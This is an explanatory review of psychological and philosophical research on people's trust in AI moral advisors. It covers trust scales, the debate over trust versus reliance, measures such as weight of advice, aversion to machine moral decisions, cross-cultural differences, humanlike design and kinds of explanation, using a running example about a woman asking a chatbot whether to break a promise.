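# What Makes People Trust an AI's Moral Judgement

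## Trust in an AI's moral judgement: what it is and how it is measured

Trust in an AI's moral judgement is people's willingness to let an artificial intelligence (AI) system influence or settle questions of right and wrong. This is separate from whether the system's moral judgement is good. Psychologists do most of the research, and philosophers and computer scientists supply many of the concepts. Much of the work concerns what people notice about a system: the reasons it gives, how clever or well-meaning it seems, which moral principle its advice follows, and whether it sides with the user.

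Suppose Marta has promised her sister not to tell anyone about the sister's gambling debts. The sister's husband is about to put the couple's savings into a house, and he asks Marta whether there is anything he should know. Marta describes the situation to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT and asks what she should do. It replies that she should tell him, because the harm he faces is large and hard to undo. Marta now has to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's advice.

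The chatbot in that exchange is an AI moral advisor, a system that recommends what someone should do about a moral problem. Marta can ignore its advice. An AI can also make the decision itself, as a self-driving car's software does when a crash is unavoidable and either the passenger or a pedestrian must be put at greater risk. Or it can enforce rules made by people, like a security robot that patrols a building and stops anyone without a pass.

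People's trust in AI depends on the system and what it is used for. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that the question "Do people trust AI?" is too broad unless it specifies which AI and for what task. In a survey of 48,340 people that they cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. A preprint by Claessens and Everett compared 20 systems and found that perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, while perceived morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Perceived morality would probably also be the stronger indicator for an AI moral advisor, since its whole task is moral.

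### What the word means

Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. In the best-known version, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, the truster expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she accepts the risk whether or not she can monitor or control that party. Marta's case fits this definition because bad advice may lead her to wreck her sister's marriage, and she can't check the advice against a known right answer beforehand.

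The same model names three traits that make someone seem worthy of trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust is only one of the model's six components. The others are these perceived traits, the truster's general propensity to trust, the risk she perceives, the risk she then takes, and the outcome, which affects how she sees the other party afterwards. Kohn and colleagues also note that the traits are the hardest part of the model to apply to machines. A machine can have ability, but people may not credit it with integrity or benevolence. Lee and See, who adapted the model to automation in 2004, replaced the three traits with performance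 (how well the system does its job), process (the methods it uses) and purpose (why its makers built it).

For moral advice, it is more useful to distinguish performance trust, which is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. People can have one without the other. Everett and colleagues observe that autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people still strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

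The division comes from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who built a questionnaire around it. According to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024), they started with 62 trust-related words from dictionaries, research papers and older scales, then used statistical grouping to reduce them to 20 items under four headings: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. Ullman later ran a study with 41 terms that deliberately included words for goodwill, such as "kind" and "looks out for others". Participants sorted the terms into bins and named the bins themselves. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that five groups emerged with every statistical method they applied.

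| Kind of trust | Dimension | Participants' most frequent names for the bin (count) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | dependable (23), reliable (14), responsible (14) |
| Performance | Competent | competent (29), skilled (17), capable (14) |
| Moral | Ethical | moral (30), loyal (15), ethical (11) |
| Moral | Transparent | honest (28), authentic (15), candid (13) |
| Moral | Benevolent | caring (21), kind (20), benevolent (13) |

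The two halves overlap a little. People called the reliability bin "responsible" exactly as often as "reliable", and responsibility seems at least partly moral.

The revised questionnaire has four words for each dimension, and participants rate how well each word fits the system, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). The performance words are reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent, competent, skilled, capable and meticulous. Moral items in the earlier version included "authentic" and "has integrity". Researchers do not always use both the performance and the moral words. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023), an experiment on empathy and a partner AI, used only the eight performance words. They suit a study of task success, but we would learn little about Marta's chatbot from them.

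*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* raises the concern that the questionnaire, which was validated online, may not work when people deal with an actual robot. This is less of a concern for text chatbots, which people use on a screen anyway, although reading about an advisor is still different from confiding in one.

Six of the twelve older scales that Everett and colleagues tabulate contain no item about morality. A widely used scale for trust in automation includes some, but it combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low score whether people think an AI advisor is incompetent or unscrupulous.

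The concepts behind these scales also come mostly from Western, industrialised countries, and the word "trust" does not translate exactly. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, note that translators render it in Yoruba as *gbekele*, which means dependability, and in Tswana as *tshepa*, an expectation that others will behave responsibly. They asked 157 people with a professional or educational interest in AI, who had grown up in 25 African countries, what trust meant to them. Many used familiar terms such as reliability in a relational sense, and respondents often said that the communities they grew up in guided their values. In the African relational philosophy that Amugongo and colleagues draw on, a person can trust someone without being certain of their ability, as long as she believes they will act in her best interest and try to meet her expectations.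 If some people think this way, ability matters less to them than the standard model implies.

The sample cannot show how common such views are, since 90 per cent of the respondents had degrees and most had links to two workshops on trust and AI. But the responses do suggest caution when comparing trust scores between countries. One systematic review, which Everett and colleagues cite, put average trust in AI at 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. They warn that such gaps may partly reflect differences in sampling, in how people use rating scales and in what the items mean across cultures.

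### From a cue to a judgement

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they estimate it from what they can see. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in its trustworthiness assessment model, which adapts psychological models of how people judge each other's personalities. For example, someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the person is an extravert.

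The chain begins with the system's characteristics, meaning everything one could in principle know about it, such as its error rate, its training data and the company that runs it. Its actual trustworthiness depends on how well these characteristics meet a given person's requirements. A diagnostic tool with 85 per cent accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might insist on 95 per cent.

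People judge how trustworthy a system is from cues, which are pieces of evidence about it. Marta sees fluent prose, a list of reasons and a company logo, and she may remember a friend saying that the chatbot once helped her. How accurate a view Marta forms depends partly on how relevant these cues are, meaning how closely they correlate with actual trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues give a humanlike manner as an example of a cue that people often use but that may be unrelated to trustworthiness, because designers can give that manner to any system, whatever its capabilities. Relevant cues must also be available. Marta might learn a good deal from the quality of the training data, but she has no access to it. She then has to detect the cue, which she may fail to do if she is in a hurry or if the information is behind an inconspicuous link. Finally, she has to interpret the cue and weigh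 it properly. People make mistakes here too. For example, lay users seem to give a handful of their own experiences with a system more weight than the results of large-scale tests.

Marta's resulting assessment of the AI is called its perceived trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to a checklist of a person's own standards, on which the person ticks some boxes, crosses out others and leaves blank those they are unsure about. Marta might tick "understood my situation" and leave "isn't just telling me what I want to hear" blank.

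Her trust in the system then depends on its perceived trustworthiness and on her general propensity to trust, which is partly specific to technology. In an English sample that Everett and colleagues cite, people's readiness to trust other humans correlated with their readiness to trust automated technology at about 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Trust makes trusting behaviour more likely, but ratings and behaviour need not match. A person may trust a system and still do the job herself because a mistake would be too serious, or follow a system she hardly trusts because time is short or everyone around her is following it. Her opinion may also become a cue for the next person, as the friend's remark was for her. Schlicker and colleagues describe such assessments spreading among designers, certifiers and users.

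Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to the truster's own standards, whereas Everett and colleagues define it by objective characteristics that make something worthy of trust. The difference hardly matters for a diagnostic tool, since nearly everyone wants correct diagnoses, but the relative definition causes a problem when applied to moral advice. If a user mainly wants an advisor to back her up, a chatbot that always agrees with her would actually be trustworthy by that definition, as well as seeming so to her. Schlicker and colleagues would answer that individual standards are not arbitrary and refer to a common understanding of what makes a system trustworthy. That deals with the oddest cases but leaves open whose standards count when people disagree about morals.

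### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting an AI at all. Their argument goes back to Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) retells the standard illustration, Immanuel Kant's daily walk. Kant kept such regular hours that the people of Königsberg could plan part of their day around him. They relied on him, but he would not have betrayed them if he had stayed in bed one morning. For Baier, trust is reliance plus an expectation of goodwill. Katherine Hawley argued instead that to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and will meet it. On the usual view, a chatbot has neither goodwill nor commitments.

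Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, developed this into a systematic case against the call for trustworthy AI by the European Commission's expert group on AI. He compares three accounts of trust. All three require the truster to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, and AI can satisfy those conditions. The affective account also requires the trustee to act out of goodwill towards the truster, and the normative account requires the trustee to have a normative commitment to the relationship. Ryan argues that AI fails both requirements because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. The rational account treats trust as a prediction about behaviour, regardless of the trustee's motive, and Ryan concludes that this is just reliance. He thinks calling it trust is harmful because it encourages people to see machines as persons and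 draws responsibility away from the companies that build and use them. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the charge that the term is nonsense to decades of philosophical work on trust.

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that an informant deserves the kind of trust we give to persons only if she believes what she tells us. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on every word, yet they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it. In Pritchard's view, generative AI cannot even be insincere, because it does not understand its own output and so cannot believe or disbelieve it. This makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. The argument depends mostly on the premise that generative AI lacks understanding, and Pritchard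 acknowledges some disagreement about that premise.

Some philosophers revise the concept of trust so that it can apply to things that are not agents. Viehoff reports that C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, so a climber can trust a rope. Philip Nickel holds that people trust a medical AI when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its proper function, while blame for failure goes to the designer. Viehoff adds a practical worry about the stricter view that only agents can properly be trusted. It implies that only agents can properly be distrusted, which would deprive people of a natural way to express suspicion of a machine.

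The other reply is empirical. In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, Landes, Claessens and Everett asked people which sentences make sense. Participants found it sensible and natural to talk of trusting the AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. In a summary of the preprint, Everett and colleagues take it to show that people think an AI can mean well and be an object of trust, much like other social agents.

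The contrast with the moon and the number five proves little by itself. As Viehoff notes, people also say that they trust Google Maps or a phone battery, so the word can sound natural even when the speaker means only reliance. The claim about good intentions is stronger evidence, since nobody thinks a battery has them. Even if people do think of AI in this way, Ryan can answer that they are wrong to. Pritchard accepts that people often trust generative AI as they would a person, but considers this an error.

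Moral trust, as Everett and colleagues use the term, requires only that people judge an AI as though it might be benevolent or honest, whether or not it is. That is enough for psychological research, but the normative question of whether people should judge AI this way remains open, even among those who build the scales. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Malle asked whether it makes sense at all to treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as agents that "have trustworthiness".

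### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, either with a single question ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") or with a questionnaire like Malle and Ullman's. Both measure stated trust. Most questionnaires mix items about the system ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") with items about the respondent's willingness to rely on it. Strictly, the items about the system measure perceived trustworthiness, but Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can or should separate the two cleanly. Researchers also ask whether people intend to use a source again. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) treats this intention as a separate outcome from perceived expertise, integrity and benevolence, and cautions against interpreting a change in any one of these as a change in overall trust.

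Trust ratings also depend on when people are asked. Kohn and colleagues explain that ratings given before any contact with a system mostly reflect the respondent's general tendency to trust, and that this influence fades with experience. They also cover physiological measures such as brain activity, which do not rely on people knowing their own attitudes but have other weaknesses.

Behavioural measures look at what people do. For moral advice the most direct is advice shift: participants judge a case, receive advice and judge the case again. Where judgement and advice lie on the same numerical scale, researchers can express the shift as the weight of advice:

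weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

In an invented example, Marta rates from 0 to 100 how acceptable it would be to break her promise. Her first rating is 30, the chatbot's advice corresponds to 80, and her final rating is 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 20 / 50 = 0.4, which means that she moved 40 per cent of the way towards the advice. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it completely, and a negative value that she moved away from it. If her first rating had already been 80, the formula would require division by zero, so it cannot measure trust in an advisor who agrees with the user from the outset. When the advice is a bare verdict ("tell him"), there is no number for the denominator, and researchers can only compare the judgements before and after.

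We cannot infer the cause of a shift from the shift alone. Marta may have changed her mind because the chatbot's reasons convinced her, in which case she might have found them just as convincing on a poster. Or she may have adopted the view because it came from the chatbot, without seeing the reasons for herself. Philosophers call this moral deference, and it is much closer to trust. Landes, Francis and Everett designed the experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) around this distinction. In the first experiment, participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. Other researchers would call the same change of mind persuasion, and Everett and colleagues complain that the field uses several terms for the same thing and also uses the same term for different things.

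Another behavioural measure is whether participants delegate the decision to the system. Here too, their motive may be something other than trust. Everett and colleagues cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly in a die-rolling task when they could delegate to an opaque algorithm. These participants may have valued the cover the algorithm gave them.

Economists measure trust with the trust game, in which one player chooses how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the sender's trust, and the amount returned measures the other player's trustworthiness. In the adapted version, the second player is an AI. Everett and colleagues argue that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what temptation the sender is trusting it to resist. The game also involves no moral advice, so it is only indirectly relevant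 to Marta's situation.

### The moral content of the experiments

Researchers who study trust in moral advice need problems on which advisors can plausibly disagree. Many use a sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several others. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever has the best overall consequences, even if that means harming someone or neglecting family or friends. Rule-based, or deontological, advice respects duties and prohibitions even when breaking them would have better consequences. Everyday problems can divide advisors in the same way. The advice to tell the husband is utilitarian insofar as it is based on preventing harm, and a rule-based advisor might reply that promises should be kept. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes research that gave participants both kinds of advice, sometimes from a human and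 sometimes from an AI.

Designs of that sort vary both the advisor and the advice. Their most informative result is often an interaction effect, in which the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that switching from rule-based to utilitarian advice lowers trust in a human advisor by one point and trust in an AI advisor by two. People then penalise both advisors for utilitarian advice, but they penalise the AI more. If the drop were one point for both, there would be no interaction, even if the AI's ratings were much lower overall.

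## Being a machine and seeming human

People usually trust a moral advisor less when they know it is a machine. How much less depends partly on whether the machine makes the decision or only gives advice. The AI's explanations, competence and manner can add to this loss of trust or offset it.

### Aversion to machine decisions

Early research on machine morality was mostly about which rules a self-driving car or a robot should follow. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. They defined aversion as finding a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does.

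They suspected that the reason was the kind of mind people think machines have. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or compassion. People credit machines with some agency, since computers can play chess and do complex calculations, but with hardly any experience. If people think moral judgement requires both, they will see a machine as unqualified however well it calculates.

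In each study, participants from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine that had to make a life-altering decision. They then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or machine to decide. The table gives the average ratings from Bigman and Gray.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
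| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike, with no mention of anyone's compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The driving and parole studies did not describe any particular decision, so participants may have expected the machine to decide badly. The surgery and drone studies address this by specifying both the decision and its result. In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. Participants objected more to the computer making the decision, even when the boy regained control of his body. In another version of the drone study, the difference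 between objections to the machine and to the human did not vary reliably between a successful strike and a failed one.

The first surgery and drone stories also described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which might have suggested the objection to participants. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study without that description and found almost the same gap. This rules out the wording as the explanation, but it isn't an independent check, because the same team ran the study with the same kind of participants. They do cite a study by Gogoll and Uhl, also from 2018, in which people playing economic games preferred to delegate decisions to humans rather than machines.

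Perceived mind statistically explained much of the aversion. In the parole study, participants rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20. Holding these ratings constant shrank the gap in permissibility by about 60 per cent. In the study where Jason dies, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Agency contributed in every study that tested it, but experience did not contribute reliably when Jason recovered.

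This kind of analysis cannot prove that perceived mind causes the aversion. In most of the studies, participants rated permissibility before they rated the machine's mind, so people who disliked the idea of a machine deciding may have rated it lower on everything. A stronger test is to change how much mind the decision-maker seems to have. Bigman and Gray did this with a human, Colonel Jones, who decides on a drone strike. Participants found his decision more permissible when the story gave him high rather than low agency (3.27 against 2.71) and high rather than low experience (3.24 against 2.76), which suggests that both capacities matter for a human decision-maker.

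### What reduced the aversion

Bigman and Gray also tried to make the machine more acceptable, most simply by giving it an advisory role. They asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people were happy for a machine to advise if a human made the final decision. But nearly a third wanted no machine involved, and Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive. The results also reveal little about what sort of advice people wanted. A doctor might consult HealthComp about the odds of success without caring what it recommends morally.

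Greater expertise helped the machine only when people could compare it directly with a doctor. When participants read that Dr Jones and HealthComp both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent chose HealthComp. That rose to 72 per cent when HealthComp's success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75. In a second experiment, each participant judged only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, and the higher success rate made no reliable difference. An average doctor scored slightly higher than an expert machine (2.94 against 2.63), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marta, who asked a chatbot whether to break her promise to her sister, is closer to the second situation. She has one advisor and no success rate to go by.

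The third change was to present the machine as having feelings. Participants listened to a recording in which HealthComp either spoke expressively and said it could feel emotions, or spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had none. Permissibility averaged 2.43 for the emotional version and 2.29 for the flat one, which is not a reliable difference. The test was weak because participants still thought the emotional machine felt very little. The emotional version raised ratings of HealthComp's experience from 1.14 to only 1.95, while Dr Jones had scored about 4 in the other surgery studies.

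These studies all used extreme cases in which participants had nothing at stake. They also didn't include non-moral decisions for comparison, so participants might have been averse to machines making any serious decision. In their review, however, Everett and colleagues report that people object more strongly to machines making moral decisions than non-moral ones. The machines in Bigman and Gray's studies were also "statistics-based" computer systems, quite unlike the chatbots people talk to now. Everett and colleagues warn that findings about trust in AI may go out of date for this reason.

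### The gap for moral advisors

Bigman and Gray measured whether people think a machine should be allowed to decide. Marta makes the decision herself, so her case depends on how far she trusts the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on this, with 6,896 participants in 12 countries. It compares people's responses to human and AI moral advisors who gave either utilitarian or rule-based advice. Participants generally trusted the human advisors more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian.

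Participants still tended to move their own moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint, apparently an earlier version of the same study, in which people updated their judgements by similar amounts after human and AI advice. People thus said they trusted the AI less than a human, but its advice shifted their judgements almost as much.

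The gap also does not seem to come from the quality of the AI's advice, since Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found it even when the human and the AI gave identical advice. When people don't know who wrote the advice, they sometimes rate the AI's more highly. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of moral responses before learning that a computer had written one of each pair, and generally rated the AI's as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational. Scientific American reports a similar result from a study in which 900 online evaluators rated advice from GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, as more moral than the human advice. Kurt Gray, who had helped to document the aversion in 2018, co-wrote that study.

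Once participants in the first of these experiments knew that one response in each pair came from a computer, they identified it about 80 per cent of the time. Some may have suspected it earlier, but if so, they still rated the AI's responses highly. The human and AI texts differed, so the ratings may only mean that the AI wrote better answers. Combined with the gap for identical advice, however, the ratings suggest that knowing the advisor is a machine lowers trust, and that good writing can make up for at least part of the loss.

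The penalty also varies with the kind of trust, and people who think a machine should not give moral advice may still think it capable. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) used Malle and Ullman's questionnaire to separate moral trust from what was then called capacity trust, roughly the same as performance trust. Robots that recommended taking action got higher capacity ratings than humans who gave the same recommendation, 5.15 against 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7. When the advice was not to act, the robots scored lower, 3.86 against 4.19, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

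A general result across 12 countries can also hide differences between them. According to Everett and colleagues, surveys find higher trust in AI in some emerging economies, including Nigeria, India and Egypt, so the gap between human and AI advisors might be smaller there. However, in a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2023, Indian participants had more capacity trust in human experts, while participants from the mostly Western countries of the OECD had more in AI.

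The two findings are compatible. Everett and colleagues note that people in collectivist societies tend to be more trusting in general, and someone who trusts AI a lot may trust human experts even more. We therefore can't infer the gap between a country's trust in humans and its trust in AI from its average trust in AI. Differences in trust also need not affect behaviour. In the study that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, both groups relied on human and AI advice to a similar degree.

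The reasons for distrust can vary too. Everett and colleagues cite a comparison of the United States and India that found similar overall trust in both countries. American participants trusted algorithms less if they worried that their distinctive traits or circumstances would be overlooked, while familiarity with the algorithm mattered more to Indian participants. The American worry seems especially relevant to moral advice. Marta might suspect that a chatbot will apply a general view about secrets and miss what is unusual about her sister's marriage.

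### When people prefer the machine

The starting level also depends on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) distinguishes making moral decisions from checking whether others comply with moral standards. In an experiment with 302 participants, the average preference for an AI was 46.9 when the job was checking compliance and 34.5 when it was making moral decisions. The difference remained after controlling for participants' existing attitudes to AI.

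Hüholt (2026) found that people were more likely to delegate a donation decision to an AI than to another person, the reverse of what Gogoll and Uhl had found in economic games. The finding comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a doctoral dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another person.

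This does not necessarily mean that participants trusted the AI's moral judgement more. Delegating made them feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. When real money was at stake, they also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's capability in a self-serving way that could justify delegating, which suggests that they believed the AI was competent partly because they wanted to delegate. People may object in principle to a machine making moral decisions, as Bigman and Gray's participants did, but still find it convenient to hand a machine an unpleasant decision of their own.

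### Making an AI seem more human

If people distrust machines for seeming to lack a mind, the obvious remedy is to make them seem more human. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* notes that many systems that make or assist with morally significant decisions already have humanlike designs, including cute avatars, to encourage acceptance and trust. Users respond to cute avatars with more warmth, empathy and forgiveness. But people may not judge an avatar's character as they would a person's. If they do not see it as a real moral decision-maker, its cute appearance may affect only how predictable or reliable they think it is.

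People sometimes respond to humanlike machines much as they do to other people. Everett and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants conformed their moral judgements to those of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans. That is evidence about social influence, but people can go along with a group they don't particularly trust.

Looking at ability, benevolence and integrity separately makes it easier to see what a humanlike impression might do. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 American Reddit users. Participants viewed a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post, and in some versions it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. Some versions added a short explanation of the output. None of these changes reliably affected how human the assistant seemed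 or any of the three trust traits.

Participants still differed in how human they found the assistant. Mao and colleagues measured this with statements such as "The AI assistant feels like a person", and examined how the answers related to trust. The table shows the average rating of each trait on a scale from 1 to 7, and how strongly each trait was linked to the assistant seeming intelligent and seeming human, with the other impression held constant. A value of 0 means no link, and 0.34 means that people who rated the assistant one standard deviation higher on the impression rated it about a third of a standard deviation higher on the trait.

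| Trait | Average rating | Link with seeming intelligent | Link with seeming human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.02 (not reliable) |
| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.49 | 0.07 (not reliable) |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The assistant scored lowest on benevolence, which was also the only trait linked to seeming human once intelligence was held constant. If the same pattern holds for moral advice, a humanlike chatbot might seem to care more about Marta without seeming any more honest or principled. That would be only a partial benefit, because moral trust involves integrity as well as goodwill.

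The results do not show that making an assistant more human would make it seem more benevolent. Participants gave all these ratings in the same survey, and feeling that the assistant was on their side may have made it seem more human to them. They did not find the assistant very human, rating it 2.61 out of 7 on average. Summarising a post about vaccines is also very different from advising someone on a family secret.

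The Karlsruhe dissertation gives reason to doubt that people always trust an AI more when they perceive more of a mind in it. Hüholt ran three further experiments with 624 participants, comparing humanlike tasks with computer-like ones, and analysed 5,394 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. People wanted more signs of experience, such as warmth and empathy, for humanlike tasks and fewer for computer-like ones, but they wanted about the same amount of agency for both. ChatGPT changed its style according to the task, but in ways that systematically differed from what users preferred. When it performed humanlike tasks, people perceived more of a mind in it and trusted it less.

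This result comes from comparing tasks, so it doesn't show that humanlike features themselves lower trust. Humanlike tasks may differ in other ways, such as how hard it is to tell whether the answer is any good. The result does show that perceiving more mind in an AI is not enough to outweigh whatever else makes people wary of it doing such tasks. A warm style doesn't always raise trust either. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports that trust depended on how well an AI's style fitted the severity of the situation.

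### Why perceived mind can raise or lower trust

The case for a humanlike AI is that having a mind qualifies someone to make moral judgements. An advisor needs agency to work out what will happen if Marta tells her brother-in-law the truth. Experience seems relevant because someone who has never felt shame or betrayal may not grasp what is at stake for the couple. Bigman and Gray cite psychological research that treats empathy as a core part of moral judgement, and suggest that ordinary people intuitively see the connection. Their results for Colonel Jones fit this account.

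Their experiment with the emotional recording suggests that feelings in a machine also have a cost. When they analysed the effect on permissibility, the increase in perceived agency contributed +0.16 and the increase in perceived experience +0.12. With both of these held constant, the emotional recording had a negative effect of −0.21. The total comes to

0.16 + 0.12 − 0.21 = 0.07

which is close to nothing. (The actual difference between the two versions was 0.14, twice this figure, because the analysis evidently measured each version from the midpoint between them.) So the emotional machine seemed better qualified, but something else about it put people off by nearly the same amount.

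Bigman and Gray think the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about machines that seem nearly but not quite human, may explain this. Gray and Daniel Wegner had earlier found that a machine can be unnerving when people perceive it as able to feel. A computer that announces its own emotions could well have this effect, but participants may also have thought the claim was false. If the problem was insincerity, a chatbot that showed understanding without claiming to feel anything might avoid it.

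A mind can also have motives of its own. In the experiment on moral compliance, 35 per cent of participants who considered an AI for the compliance role mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who considered it for moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* suggests that people expect humans, but not machines, to be tempted to relax standards when it suits them. Seeming human could therefore make a machine less appealing for this role. Marta might value the same detachment in a chatbot that does not know her family, even if she would rather confide in someone who could sympathise.

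Finally, a humanlike role may raise the abilities people think an AI needs more than the abilities they think it has. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries in which people feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have matched the job's requirements less well. This could explain the Karlsruhe result. ChatGPT may seem to have slightly more of a mind when it comforts someone than when it debugs code, but comforting someone may seem to require far more of one. Trust could then fall even as perceived mind rose, because the shortfall would grow. Testing this would require an experiment that keeps the task and the advice the same and changes only how human the AI seems.

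## Explanations and stated reasons

Computer scientists have put a lot of work into "explainable AI", partly because the inner workings of many AI systems are hard to follow. Explanations might also reassure people who are wary of a machine's moral judgement, but Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explainability increases trust as mixed. One reason may be that "explainability" covers several things, which could affect people quite differently.

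### Four kinds of explanation

Marta's chatbot advised her to tell her brother-in-law about her sister's gambling debts. The table lists four kinds of explanation it could have given with this advice, and how each might affect her.

| What Marta learns | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works inside | How the chatbot turns her message into an answer | How predictable the chatbot seems, and whether she accepts its method |
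| Which inputs mattered | The size of the savings counted for a lot and the promise for little | Whether she thinks it considered the right things |
| The likely consequences | If she speaks, her sister may cut her off; if she doesn't, the couple may lose their savings | How serious the choice seems, and how responsible she feels for it |
| Moral reasons for the verdict | People are entitled to know about a debt before they commit their savings | What she thinks is right, and what values she thinks the chatbot has |

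The workings and the inputs show how the chatbot reached its answer. Marta could use them to check the chatbot, for instance to find out whether it had ignored the promise. The consequences and the moral reasons concern her own problem, and she can assess them without knowing anything about the chatbot.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is one that someone acts on, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. A chatbot can give Marta a good normative reason for telling the husband even if that reason played no part in producing its answer.

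A sentence can also combine two kinds of explanation. When the chatbot told Marta that the harm to the husband would be large and hard to undo, it was both predicting a consequence and giving that consequence as a moral reason.

### How much people want to see inside

People generally say that they want to understand how an AI reaches its decisions. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about this in seven studies. In the first study, 170 participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate. They were told that an AI is explainable if people can understand, in non-technical terms, how it arrives at a decision. They rated twenty uses of AI from 1 ("not at all" important) to 5 ("extremely" important). The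 median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

It made no reliable difference whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a human. Bigman and Gray's participants had been much more willing to accept a machine as an advisor than as the decision-maker. So people may accept an AI advisor more readily but still want just as much explanation from it.

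Participants in a later study thought explainability was more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something in short supply, such as vaccines. They wanted it at every level of the AI's accuracy they were asked about, from 60 to 90 per cent.

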